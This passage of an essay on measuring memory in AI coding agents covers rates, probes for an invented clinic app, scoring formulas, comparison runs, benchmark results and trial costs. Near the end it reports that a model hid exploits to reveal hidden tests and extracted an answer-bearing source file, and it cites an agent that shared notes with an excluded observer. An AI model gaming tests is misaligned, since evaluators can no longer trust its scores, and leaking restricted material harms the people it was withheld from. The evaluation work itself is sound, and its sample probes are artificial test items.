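re-proposal rate = re-proposals ÷ chances to re-propose

violation rate = violations ÷ standing decisions that applied

outdated-use rate = uses of outdated facts ÷ facts changed

reminder rate = reminders from colleagues ÷ weeks

A chance to re-propose is a task for which a rejected or existing solution looks like an obvious answer. The search for free appointments in week 14 is a chance to re-propose nightly copies, but a repair to the login page isn't. For violations, the tester counts each decision once for every task it applies to, so a rule that applies to six tasks adds six to the denominator. The outdated-use rate should include only changed facts needed for a later task, and it can exceed 1 because an agent may rely on the same old fact several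 times.

Counting an agent's mistakes without counting its chances to make them can rank agents in the wrong order, and it gives a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. Suppose that over four months one agent re-proposes rejected ideas three times and another does so six times. If the first mostly fixed bugs and had four chances to make this mistake, while the second designed new features and had forty, their rates are 75% and 15%, so the second agent did much better despite its higher count.

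The tester should write down the opportunities before seeing the agent's work. Afterwards it is tempting to recognise an opportunity mainly where the agent failed, which inflates the rate. The number of opportunities matters as well. If an agent gets through *n* independent chances without a mistake, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is

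1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With four chances this is 53%, and with thirty it is about 10%. A clean record on four probes therefore says very little.

The reminder rate is the least reliable of the four figures, because the amount of work varies from week to week and some colleagues notice more than others. A team that has stopped reading the agent's code will rarely remind it of anything. It is better to track the rate over time with the same reviewers and to report reminders per merged change as well.

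### A database decision that changes twice

A decision that changes during the project tests more of the eight behaviours than one that stays the same. Suppose the clinic team agrees in week 2 that every service (each separately running part of the app) will keep its data in the PostgreSQL database. The backend lead wants this because PostgreSQL can save a booking and its confirmation together or not at all.

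In week 6, the security officer amends the decision. Services have been storing patients' names and phone numbers in their own tables, but the contract with the clinics requires the team to erase a patient's details within a day of a request. From now on, a service may store only the patient's ID and must fetch everything else from the accounts service.

In week 10, the operations engineer shows that sending thousands of text-message reminders at eight each morning is slowing down bookings. The team moves only the reminder service to Redis, a faster and simpler data store, because losing a record of a reminder does little harm.

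By week 14, the PostgreSQL rule still applies to everything except reminders. The rule about patients' details applies to everything, including reminders, because it never depended on the choice of database. Three probes can test whether the agent knows what each rule covers.

| Probe | Request in week 14 | The agent must | The agent must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted use | "Please build a waiting list that offers cancelled slots to the next patient." | Use PostgreSQL; store patient IDs | Follow reminders to Redis; store names or phone numbers |
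| Outdated premise | "Patients want to snooze reminders. Please add a table for that to PostgreSQL with the other reminder data, and include the phone number so we can text them again." | Put the snoozes in Redis; tell the product manager that reminder data has moved; fetch the number when the text goes out | Add anything to PostgreSQL; store the number |
| Reason and limits | "Could payments use Redis, as reminders do? And how long do we keep payment records?" | Explain that a payment and its booking need the guarantee from week 2; say that the team never settled how long to keep records; ask the security officer | Approve Redis because reminders use it; invent a period |

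An agent with no memory would probably pick PostgreSQL for the waiting list anyway, because it is such a common choice. That part of the probe mainly catches agents that apply the exception from week 10 too broadly, and the rule about patient IDs is a better test of memory. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding every task that a model could solve without the history, and a team could screen its probes in the same way.

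Here are two invented answers to the request about snoozed reminders. Agent A puts the snoozes in Redis under the patient's ID, fetches the phone number when a text goes out, and replies, "Done, patients can now snooze reminders." Agent B replies, "Reminder data moved to Redis in week 10 because the morning rush was slowing down bookings, so I've put the snoozes there. I've saved the phone number with each one, as you asked."

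Each agent does two of the three things that the key requires. A fails to correct the product manager, who will go on thinking that reminders are in PostgreSQL, and B fails to fetch the number from the accounts service. B also does one of the two forbidden things. Uddin and colleagues have a formula for such cases, which they call Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy:

FAMA = max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *F*)), where *λ* = *N*_f ÷ (*N*_p + *N*_f)

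*P* is the share of required items in the answer, and *F* is the share of outdated items that the answer avoids. This example has three required items (*N*_p) and two outdated items (*N*_f), so *λ* is 0.4. Agent A scores 0.67 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.67, and Agent B scores 0.67 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.47.

A marker who looked only for correct information would rate them equally, and one who went by impressions would probably prefer B, which gives the week and the reason. In Memora, penalizing outdated information changed the ranking of two memory systems. Over a month of simulated conversations, MemoryOS beat Nemori by 112.8 to 105.4 on required information alone (out of 300, for three types of task). After the penalty, Nemori led by 90.0 to 84.4.

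FAMA has two weaknesses for a project like this one. According to *SLICE-Mem* (2026), which also uses FAMA, the evaluator sets *P* to zero if a question has no required items. A probe whose only item is "must not build nightly copies" would then score zero whatever the agent did, so every probe needs at least one required item. The formula also gives every item the same weight. Storing the phone number lowers B's score by only 0.2 beyond the loss for the missing lookup, though it could put the team in breach of its contract. A tester should record serious violations separately so that a good average doesn't hide them.

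The logs would show where B's memory failed. If the rule from week 6 was in the context window, B found it but didn't use it, perhaps out of deference to the product manager. Otherwise, the rule may have been filed under PostgreSQL, and a search for notes on Redis missed it.

Questions about how a decision changed are particularly hard. *MemTrace* (2026) scores models separately on what is true now, what used to be true, and how it changed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66%, 60% and 32% on these early in a long history, and 40%, 47% and 11% late in it. By then it did better on past facts than on current ones. If the same happens in projects, an agent in week 14 might describe the choice from week 2 accurately but get the current one wrong.

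The tester can also keep the agent out of the discussion in week 10 and let it return afterwards. *TRACE* (2026) runs a similar test with 137 Memora questions. An agent leaves at one of three points and returns at the end, and its score depends on whether it keeps the information that still applies, learns what it missed and drops what no longer applies.

### Who does the marking

Automatic tests can mark much of this example. A script can snooze a reminder and check that no phone number appears in either database. Its mark will be the same every time and won't depend on how well the agent writes. But it checks only what its author thought of, and would miss a number that the agent had written to a log file. It also can't check whether the agent gave the product manager a proper correction.

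Many studies use another AI model to judge written answers. Uddin and colleagues had three models vote yes or no on each item of the key, and the outcome matched human judgement 88.3% of the time. If mistakes are independent, there is a 54% chance that all five marks on a probe like the one about snoozed reminders match a human's. This level of agreement is good enough to compare two agents over hundreds of items but rather poor for deciding whether an agent passed one particular probe.

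Chao and colleagues report 95.8% agreement between their judge and humans. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, though, when nearly all answers are wrong. If two markers each call 90% of answers wrong at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e) ÷ (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance. If 90% of answers were wrong, 95.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The people who checked Memora's marks agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86 to 0.90. The judge in *STALE* and the top scorer among the existing systems were both Gemini models, so a second judge from another company would be a sensible precaution.

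The scoring method can matter more than the choice of agent. Shi and colleagues tested the memory system Mem0 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. On simple questions, Mem0 scored lowest when they counted the words its answers shared with a reference answer. It scored highest, at 56%, when a judge marked the same kind of question for correctness.

Team members are the best people to mark anything that depends on knowing the project, such as whether an agent had good grounds to reopen a rejected idea. METR's maintainers agreed with each other much more closely than outside contractors did when grading the same work. Someone should remove names and telltale phrasing from the answers before marking, so that the markers don't know which agent or person produced each one. The markers also need the answer key and links to the original discussions, because by week 14 some of them will have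 forgotten the reason for the rule about patients' details, and the reviewer who joined in week 9 will never have heard it.

To save people's time, a team might let scripts mark the code and a model mark the text one item at a time. Two colleagues could then mark a random sample and calculate kappa for their own project. If the model and the colleagues disagree mostly about one item, such as whether a reminder was relevant, the wording of the key is probably the cause, and the team should rewrite that item and mark it again.

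## Separating memory from general ability

An agent can pass a probe without remembering anything. In week 14 of the clinic project, a strong model might read the calendar code, notice that every screen queries the clinics live, and guess that this was deliberate. A weaker model might have the exchange about nightly copies in its context and still write a search that crashes. A tester who records only which search worked would credit the stronger model with a memory it doesn't have.

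Ordinary coding benchmarks don't distinguish these cases well because the agent can find most of what it needs on disk. In the tests that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) covers, agents recovered after compaction by rereading their files, so scores hardly changed. But their summaries had dropped rules about how to work and what not to do, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for them. An agent on the clinic project could lose the rule about patients' phone numbers in the same way and still score as well as before.

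### The comparison runs

A tester can find out what memory contributes by repeating a task and changing only what the agent knows about the past. In the baseline run, the persistent agent uses its own memory as usual.

| Comparison run | What the agent or person has | What the difference from the ordinary run shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The code, but nothing retained from earlier sessions | Whether retained information helped or hurt | Why it didn't help more |
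| Evidence-given condition | Exactly the past information the task needs | What failures to store or find information cost | Whether the agent would have thought to look |
| Whole record | The entire team record in the context window | Whether the memory store beats plain reading | What happens once the record outgrows the window |
| Notes only | A fresh agent with the saved notes and the code | How much depends on things missing from the notes | Whether the notes or their reader caused a failure |
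| Human newcomer | The code and the record, but no time on the team | How the agent compares with a capable stranger | How much either of them relied on the record |
| Human veteran | First-hand experience of the project | How far the agent is from an experienced colleague | Whether the veteran's lead comes from memory of discussions or familiarity with the code |

For the run without memory, the tester copies the repository as it stands in week 14 and removes the memory store, the saved summaries, the session log and any instruction file written during the project. Comments and commit messages also record decisions, but leaving them in is closer to what a replacement agent would find. The tester should report whether they were kept.

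Taking memory away also shortens the text the model reads, which may affect its work whatever the text says. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 tasks from real repositories, checks for this by replacing the memory with a passage of everyday sentences. The three models that received the passage scored 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no added text, although differences of that size could be chance. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used a stricter version of this check. The researchers copied runs when the context was first replaced, then continued the copies with the run's own notes, blank notes or notes from another task. Compared with the run's own notes, success fell by 14.1 points with blank notes and by 11.5 with notes from another task, so the content of the notes mattered.

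A tester can also delete a single entry from an agent's memory. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter it. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its memory files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other goals didn't change. A tester could run a similarly precise test on the clinic agent by deleting only the entry about nightly copies.

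All these runs start from code the agent wrote with its memory intact, so the difference leaves out whatever memory contributed over the first thirteen weeks. To include that, the team would need to run a second agent without memory from the start, on its own copy of the project.

The evidence-given condition shows how much of the remaining failure is unrelated to storage or search. In a robotics example from *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the system without memory made the right choice 53% of the time and completed 39% of its tasks. With full memory, it always chose correctly but completed only 74%. Giving it the right facts could not raise that figure, because the remaining failures were in carrying out the choice.

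On a software team, though, giving the agent the evidence also hints that the evidence is relevant. An agent that receives the ten-minute exchange from week 2 along with the request for a free-appointment search will look for a connection between the search and the nightly copies. The tester could weaken the hint by mixing the exchange with nine unrelated ones of similar length.

Putting everything in the window avoids the hint but can use far more input tokens. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve up to 35 earlier tasks from a repository before each test task. On 133 difficult tasks, it succeeded 35.3% of the time without memory, 39.6% with the full logs of that earlier work in its window, and 41.6% with a memory system called A-Mem. The full logs cut the number of steps from about 185 to 113 but used five times as many input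 tokens as A-Mem. These were logs of the agent's own work, and months of team chat may be harder to use.

The notes-only run can follow the procedure in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), where the agent resumes a half-finished task with only the original instructions and the compacted notes, while the files, model and budget stay the same. This is mainly useful for agents that run in long sessions. If an agent already starts every session from its notes, the notes-only run is the same as the ordinary one, and any difference between their results shows how much results vary by chance.

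People are harder to use for comparison because they can attempt each probe only once. The tester needs a different person for each condition, or several similar probes, and with so few people the results depend heavily on who they are. METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors had this problem. Still, if a veteran does no better than a newcomer on a probe, the probe probably doesn't depend on the project's history. And if a veteran has forgotten what happened in week 2, it would be unfair to expect the agent to remember it.

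### Memory gain and the share of the possible gain

The memory gain is the score with retained information minus the score of the same agent without it:

memory gain = *S*(with) − *S*(without)

A gain of 15 points may be most of what was available or only a little of it. The evidence-given score, *S*(evidence), provides the scale:

share of possible gain = (*S*(with) − *S*(without)) ÷ (*S*(evidence) − *S*(without))

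Suppose an agent passes 40% of probes without memory, 55% with it and 80% when the tester gives it the evidence. Its memory gain is 15 of a possible 40 points, or 37.5%. Better storage and search could add at most 25 more points. The agent fails the remaining 20% of probes because of other weaknesses, such as misreading the request or writing faulty code.

Suppose a second agent scores 72%, 76% and 88%. Its gain is 4 points out of a possible 16, or 25%. The team should probably choose the second agent, because it passes 76% of probes and the first passes 55%, but the first has the better memory. If the first agent's memory system works with the second agent's model, the team might benefit from combining the two.

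By the same calculation, the best search method in Shen and colleagues' test of filling in missing details achieved 47% of the possible gain.

The share becomes meaningless when there is little to gain. For each of its tasks, *VibeMemBench* has a short lesson from earlier work in the same repository that had helped a reference model. The model GLM-5 solved 55.0% of tasks without memory and 57.4% with these lessons, a possible gain of 2.4 points. It solved 57.0% with the memory system MemoryOS, a share of 83%, and 49.5% with Mem0, a share of −229%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lessons made no difference, so the formula divides by zero. A tester should calculate the share only when the possible gain is clearly larger than the random variation between runs. The share can also exceed 100%, because an agent's own notes may contain useful things that the lessons don't, such as where to find a file.

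Random variation is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent passes 16 of 40 probes (40%) without memory and 22 (55%) with it, with ten probes changing from fail to pass and four from pass to fail. If memory made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. With 160 probes and the same proportions, the figure would be well under 1%.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends an A/A calibration, which compares two sets of runs under identical conditions to see how large a difference arises by chance. In the study, reminding a small coding agent of its last finding after each compaction had no measurable benefit. A tester who ran each condition once could easily have reported a gain or a loss.

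### PAST-Bench

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison with and without memory on seven models and several agent programs. Its 204 sessions are grouped into 26 families of seven to nine related sessions. In most families, later sessions test whether the agent uses what it was taught in earlier ones. In one family, the agent learns that outside observers at a meeting must not receive the source notes. When later asked to share a note "with the people who should receive it", an agent called Hermes sent it to everyone, including the observer.

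The families cover four abilities: recalling facts and preferences, reusing a multi-step procedure, looking up information the researchers saved in advance, and replacing an old fact or rule with a new one. Some control sessions contain distractions, outdated memories or the wrong procedure, to catch agents that score well by taking a shortcut.

Every session starts with an empty context window. The agent can reach what earlier sessions left behind, through its own memory, saved procedures or history search, only if persistence is on. Xue and colleagues hold the model, agent, prompt, tools, context window, output limits and compaction policy fixed within each pair of runs. They don't use the first session of a family as the baseline, since its task may be easier or harder than the later ones.

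Quality of the work makes up 80% of each score, and 20% depends on recovering from tool errors. A safety violation reduces the score to zero. These are the results with Hermes, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Off | On | Gain | Facts | Procedures | Look-up | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
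| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

On facts and preferences, memory raised the scores of both Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 by about 0.26. Opus went from 0.32 without memory to 0.58 with it, and MiniMax went from 0.50 to 0.77. Comparing only the scores with memory would make Opus's memory seem much worse than MiniMax's, but the gap between them was already there in the run without memory.

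Memory helped fairly little with look-up, where the information was in the store from the start and the agent only had to consult it at the right moment. The clinic agent has to do something similar in week 14.

Xue and colleagues also ran MiniMax-M2.7 in five agent programs. Hermes+ is their own extension of Hermes.

| Agent | Facts | Procedures | Look-up | Updates | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
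| Hermes+ | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Hermes | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| nanobot | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| ZeroClaw | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.08 |

Agent-Zero did worse with its memory than without it, even though it had four times as long per task as Hermes. Hermes and nanobot tied overall, but nanobot made most of its gain on updates. The coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code, also running on MiniMax-M2.7, gained on all four abilities.

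Small differences in these tables mean little. Over three runs, the overall gain had a standard deviation of 0.04 for Hermes and 0.06 for Hermes+, so Xue and colleagues don't claim that Hermes+ is better overall.

Their experiments also show that an agent's memory gain can rise while its work gets worse. When they made Hermes check its memory before certain actions, its gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but its score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gain rose only because the score without memory fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38. Perhaps an agent that has to consult its memory gets stuck when there is none. Whatever the reason, testers should report both scores alongside the gain.

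PAST-Bench has several limits for anyone choosing an agent for a software team. The tasks are synthetic and mostly concern a personal assistant's work, such as notes and support tickets. Each task family is separate, so an agent never has to pick out a session from months of other history. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 helped to write the tasks and marking rules, and both were also tested. The MiniMax model that marks open-ended answers came within 0.25 of the human score on only 69% of a sample of 48. An agent that makes no tool errors gets 0.2 even if its work is worthless, which accounts for part of the high scores without memory. The benchmark also doesn't test agents with the relevant evidence supplied, so nobody can calculate what share of the possible gain they achieved.

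Some prompts also cue the agent to use its memory, by telling it to check its library for a saved procedure or by referring to a list that somebody "previously settled". The product manager's request in week 14 contains no such cue, so the gains on look-up, already modest, may be even smaller in the clinic project.

### When memory makes the work worse

Agent-Zero isn't the only agent that would do better with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines how outdated information can make memory harmful. Its main test has 160 tasks in four phases of 40, repeated with 50 random seeds. The agent has to pick the tool that currently works, without being told when the right choice changes. The right choices are stable in the first phase, change slightly in the second, reverse completely in the third, and return to what they were in the fourth.

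An append-only memory, which keeps everything it stores in use, did well while conditions were stable. During the reversal its success rate fell to 0.210, below the 0.309 of an agent without memory. The old entry still matched the task, so the agent retrieved it and kept picking the tool that no longer worked, while the agent without memory sometimes guessed right. A memory that replaces each entry with the latest success also scored 0.210, because an agent that never tries another tool has no new success to record. Zhou and colleagues' own system, which withdraws an entry after repeated contrary evidence, scored 0.950.

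They express the damage as a pollution index, which is the loss relative to having no memory:

(*S*(without) − *S*(with)) ÷ *S*(without)

Here it is about 0.32, so memory reduced the agent's success by almost a third. The result was nearly the same with tools that processed real files, at 0.203 with append-only memory and 0.298 without.

Fixed rules made the choices in these tests instead of a language model, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would affect a real agent. Zhou and colleagues also give a general condition. If an outdated entry reaches the agent with probability *ξ* and the agent then follows it with probability *η*, memory does more harm than good when *ξη* is greater than the benefit from entries that are still correct. For example, if an old rule turns up in half of the clinic agent's tasks and the agent follows it in 40% of those, memory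 has to improve the rest of its work by more than 20 points to be worth having.

Language models follow outdated entries, some more than others. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) asked two models 74 questions, each with the current fact and one other entry in view. When the other entry was irrelevant, both models answered every question correctly. When it was an older version of the same fact, Qwen2.5 answered only 33 correctly and Qwen3 answered 65, although the prompt indicated which statement was newer.

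Marking old entries as superseded helps only if the system marks the right ones. In *TASK Memory* (2026), one setup with Qwen3-8B answered 33% of questions about revised facts correctly, and 86% with perfect marking. But with Llama-3.1-8B, perfect marking lowered accuracy from 70% to 59%. A cruder automatic method wrongly withdrew 47% of the entries in a collection about a single subject. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that lost the record of a permanent allergy because it had filed the allergy under current health, where a passing cold replaced it. A system could likewise lose the clinic team's rule about patients' details if it filed the rule under databases and then recorded the move to Redis.

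An agent that deletes old memory entries may repeat actions that were already rejected. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents that overwrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that kept adding to it. Keeping old entries could likewise help a software team's agent remember rejected designs.

An entry can also be wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) studied two agents whose memories contained proposals that users had never acknowledged. The agents presented these proposals as established facts in 86% to 100% of cases. In the clinic project, "a developer suggested copying the calendars every night" could become "the app copies the calendars every night", and the agent would build a feature the team had rejected.

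An average gain can hide this kind of harm. In Chen and colleagues' test, an agent using A-Mem gained 13.2 points from tasks it had failed without it but lost 6.9 points on tasks it had solved without it, for a net gain of 6.3. Chen and colleagues attribute most such losses to agents reusing a memory without checking whether it still applied.

The tester should count rescues as a share of the tasks that failed without memory, and harm as a share of those that succeeded, because those are the only tasks where each could occur. In *VibeMemBench*, 42% of comparisons involved a task that the model solved every time without memory, which partly explains why 11 of its 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than no memory. Harm is also hard to rule out with a small test. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) had only 16 cases in which a relevant memory could have done harm,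 too few to detect a harm rate below 44%.

### Probes that the code can't answer

Memory can produce a gain only on probes that need it. A test designer can check whether a probe needs memory by imagining two teams that have exactly the same code in week 14, where only one team ever discussed nightly copies. If the agent should respond the same way to both, the probe measures engineering skill.

By this standard, the free-appointment search is only partly a test of memory. Without knowing about week 2, a good engineer could still work out that copied calendars go out of date and confirm each slot live. Only an agent with access to the history could tell the product manager that the team rejected nightly copies and why, so the tester should score that explanation separately. The rule about patient IDs has a similar weakness, since by week 14 the agent can copy the pattern from other services.

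The best probes use somewhat arbitrary decisions that nobody has implemented yet. Suppose the team agreed in week 8 to give cancelled slots to whoever has waited longest, except at three named clinics that prefer to phone patients themselves. Even a highly skilled agent could not deduce which three clinics the team exempted.

To check a probe, the tester runs the agent with the code but without the team record or any memory. The strongest model available is best for this, because it is the most likely to find another way to the answer. If the agent passes, the tester should be able to see from its log how it did so, perhaps by finding the decision in a code comment, a commit message or the name of a test. One run isn't enough. By the formula for clean records in the previous section, even an agent that fails ten times out of ten could have a true pass rate of up to 26%. If a probe has only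 two plausible answers, the agent will often guess correctly, so the key should also require the reason.

An agent tested on a public project may find the answer online. Without memory, Chen and colleagues' agent solved 93% of 344 well-known programming tasks when it could search the web, often because it found the published fix. When they blocked the relevant sites and told it not to look for solutions, it solved 73%. Blocking the web doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so a private or invented project is safer.

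After choosing the probes, the tester has to rerun the agent without memory to get the baseline. Chen and colleagues picked their 133 difficult tasks because the agent had solved each of them in at most one of three runs, a success rate of no more than 33.3%. In new runs under the same conditions, it solved 35.3%. Some of the earlier failures were bad luck, and a tester who used those runs as the baseline would have attributed the improvement to memory.

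Finally, the tester can change the record instead of removing it. One copy of the agent gets the real discussion from week 8, and another gets a version that names three different clinics. If both build the same waiting list, the agent isn't using the record, even if the list works well.

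## Running the test on a real project

All the comparison runs in the previous section need a project with months of history. In a full trial, the agent joins a team in week 1 and works there for about four months, so the history builds up during the trial and the agent has to work with whatever people decide along the way. No cheaper test is as realistic, but the tester can't repeat the project, and a trial big enough to compare two agents could cost tens of millions of dollars.

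### From choosing the team to marking the work

The clinic app would suit a full trial. Several people make decisions about it, some of those decisions change, and its private code was not in any model's training data. A port like Bun's would be a poor choice because the old program already determines most of what the new one should do. The tester also has to make sure that someone who knows about the test can stop a bad change before it reaches patients.

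The team shouldn't be free to pick the agent's tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the organisation's own trials of how much AI speeds up developers as unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up, so the data probably understated the benefit. In a memory trial, colleagues might give the agent only self-contained tickets, leaving it few chances to forget anything. It's safer for the team to agree to take part before it knows which agent it will get, and for a fixed rule to assign the tickets. METR also found that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes hours per task a poor measure.

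Next, the tester writes down which channels and meeting transcripts the agent receives, whether it reads everything or only messages that mention it, what it may merge, and whose instructions it follows. If one agent gets the transcripts and another doesn't, the trial compares their access as much as their memory.

The answer key has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. An agent that works on a company's systems for four months has plenty of time to find an answer key left in a shared folder.

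Before week 1, the tester registers the measures by depositing a dated plan that nobody can later change unnoticed. In it, the tester names one main measure, defines it exactly, and states which results would count for the agent, against it, or neither way. Without such a plan, the tester could choose among the eight behaviours and four rates described earlier after seeing the results. With twelve independent measures and no real difference between two agents, there is a 46% chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference at the 5% level.

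During the project, an observer from outside the team lists each week's decisions, including rejected ideas, and works out which later tasks could depend on them. Many probes will arise naturally. For others, the product manager can time real tickets to arrive two, six or twelve weeks after the decision, which shows whether the agent handles older decisions less well. Invented requests waste the team's time and may reveal the test.

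A tester can usually use each decision for only one test. If a reviewer explains the problem with nightly copies in week 14, a similar request in week 15 tests whether the agent remembers that explanation rather than the original decision. To get several runs from one request, the tester can copy the repository and the memory store when the request arrives, and do the comparison runs on the copies.

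Colleagues log every reminder they give the agent, with the date, the fact they reminded it of, and whether it had asked. They also log any of its mistakes that they fixed without telling it. People tire of forms, so marking the message with a particular emoji may work better. The observer can check the log by reading all the chat from a few randomly chosen weeks. If the chat contains ten reminders and the log has only six for those weeks, the true rate is probably well above the logged one.

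The plan also needs a rule for what to do when a new model is released. Keeping one version throughout prevents model changes from affecting the results, but the maker may withdraw that version, and the team may resent working with an outdated agent. If the team switches, the tester can run the same probes with the old and new models on copies of the same memory store, so that any difference in scores comes from the model. All projects in the trial should switch in the same week.

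At the end, markers grade the work blind, as described earlier. It's worth asking them to guess which agent or person produced each piece, because if they're right much more often than chance, the marking wasn't really blind.

### The price of a clear answer

Suppose a project takes five engineers four months and each engineer costs $15,000 per month, for a total of $300,000. Suppose also that each project gives a single result, such as whether the agent finished without seriously violating a standing decision, and that one agent succeeds in 50% of projects and another in 70%.

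The number of projects needed for each agent is

*n* = (1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Here *n* is about 93. Two arms, meaning two groups of projects with one agent each, make 186 projects and cost roughly $56 million.

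The cost depends heavily on the difference in success rates. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 90% one takes about 20 projects per arm, or $12 million, while distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 387, or $232 million. If a buyer is hesitating between two agents, their success rates are probably close.

These figures leave out the cost of the agent, which is no longer minor. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate, the agent would cost $192,000 over 80 working days, adding nearly $36 million for 186 projects. A software team might use much less, but a budget is still hard to set because usage can change quickly. The median at OpenAI was $1,500 a day in September.

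However, for a company that would have built the software anyway, the engineers' wages aren't an extra cost. Its extra costs are mainly the observer, the marking and any damage the agent does. An outside laboratory that has to hire teams would pay for everything. But few companies have 186 comparable projects, so this design would be impractical for most even if the labour were free.

### Forty probes are not forty projects

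A project can contain many probes, so the tester can compare the share that each agent passes. But results on probes in the same project tend to be correlated. For example, if nobody connected the meeting transcripts to the harness, the agent will fail every probe about a meeting, and if the team writes clear summaries, all of the probes will be easier.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if results from the same project are no more alike than results from different ones, and 1 if they are identical. With *k* projects of *m* probes each, the number of independent observations they are worth is

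*k* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 40 probes in each of 10 projects and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 8.8, so the 400 observations count as about 45 independent ones. Adding probes to each project soon stops helping, as these figures show for telling a 50% pass rate from a 70% one at the same correlation.

| Probes per project | Worth, in independent observations | Projects per arm | Engineers' cost, both arms |
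|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93 | $55.8 million |
| 5 | 2.8 | 34 | $20.4 million |
| 10 | 3.6 | 27 | $16.2 million |
| 20 | 4.2 | 23 | $13.8 million |
| 40 | 4.5 | 21 | $12.6 million |
| No limit | 5 | 19 | $11.4 million |

The first ten probes save almost $40 million, and the next thirty save less than $4 million. Ten good probes per project are probably better than forty hurried ones, unless the tester wants separate results for several behaviours.

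The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it for this kind of trial. With 40 probes per project, a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the requirement to 7 projects per arm, while 0.5 would raise it to 48. The formula somewhat underestimates the number needed when groups are as small as seven. A pilot with two or three projects would give only a rough estimate of the correlation, so it would be safer to plan for a value at the high end of the plausible range.

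Measuring memory gain takes fewer projects because the tester can run the same probe with and without memory on copies of the same project. Whatever makes that project easy or hard then affects both runs. The tester can therefore estimate fairly well how much memory helps on one real project, but that estimate is weak evidence of how much it would help another team.

### Sixteen weeks is a long time

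Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks (the median for February 2024 to June 2026). At that rate, it would change about twice during a sixteen-week trial. With a month to prepare and another to mark the work, the results would arrive in week 24, when the team might no longer choose the agent it had tested. The results might still apply to the memory system, but a system that helps one model can hurt another, so the tester would have to check whether they hold for the new model.

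Outside evaluators usually get far less time than that. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over 10 business days. A four-month trial would not fit in that time, so full trials will mostly cover models already on sale.

### What METR's time horizon leaves out

The best-known measure of how AI agents cope with long work is METR's time horizon, and it may seem to make a full trial unnecessary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

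*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 16 hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent worked. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

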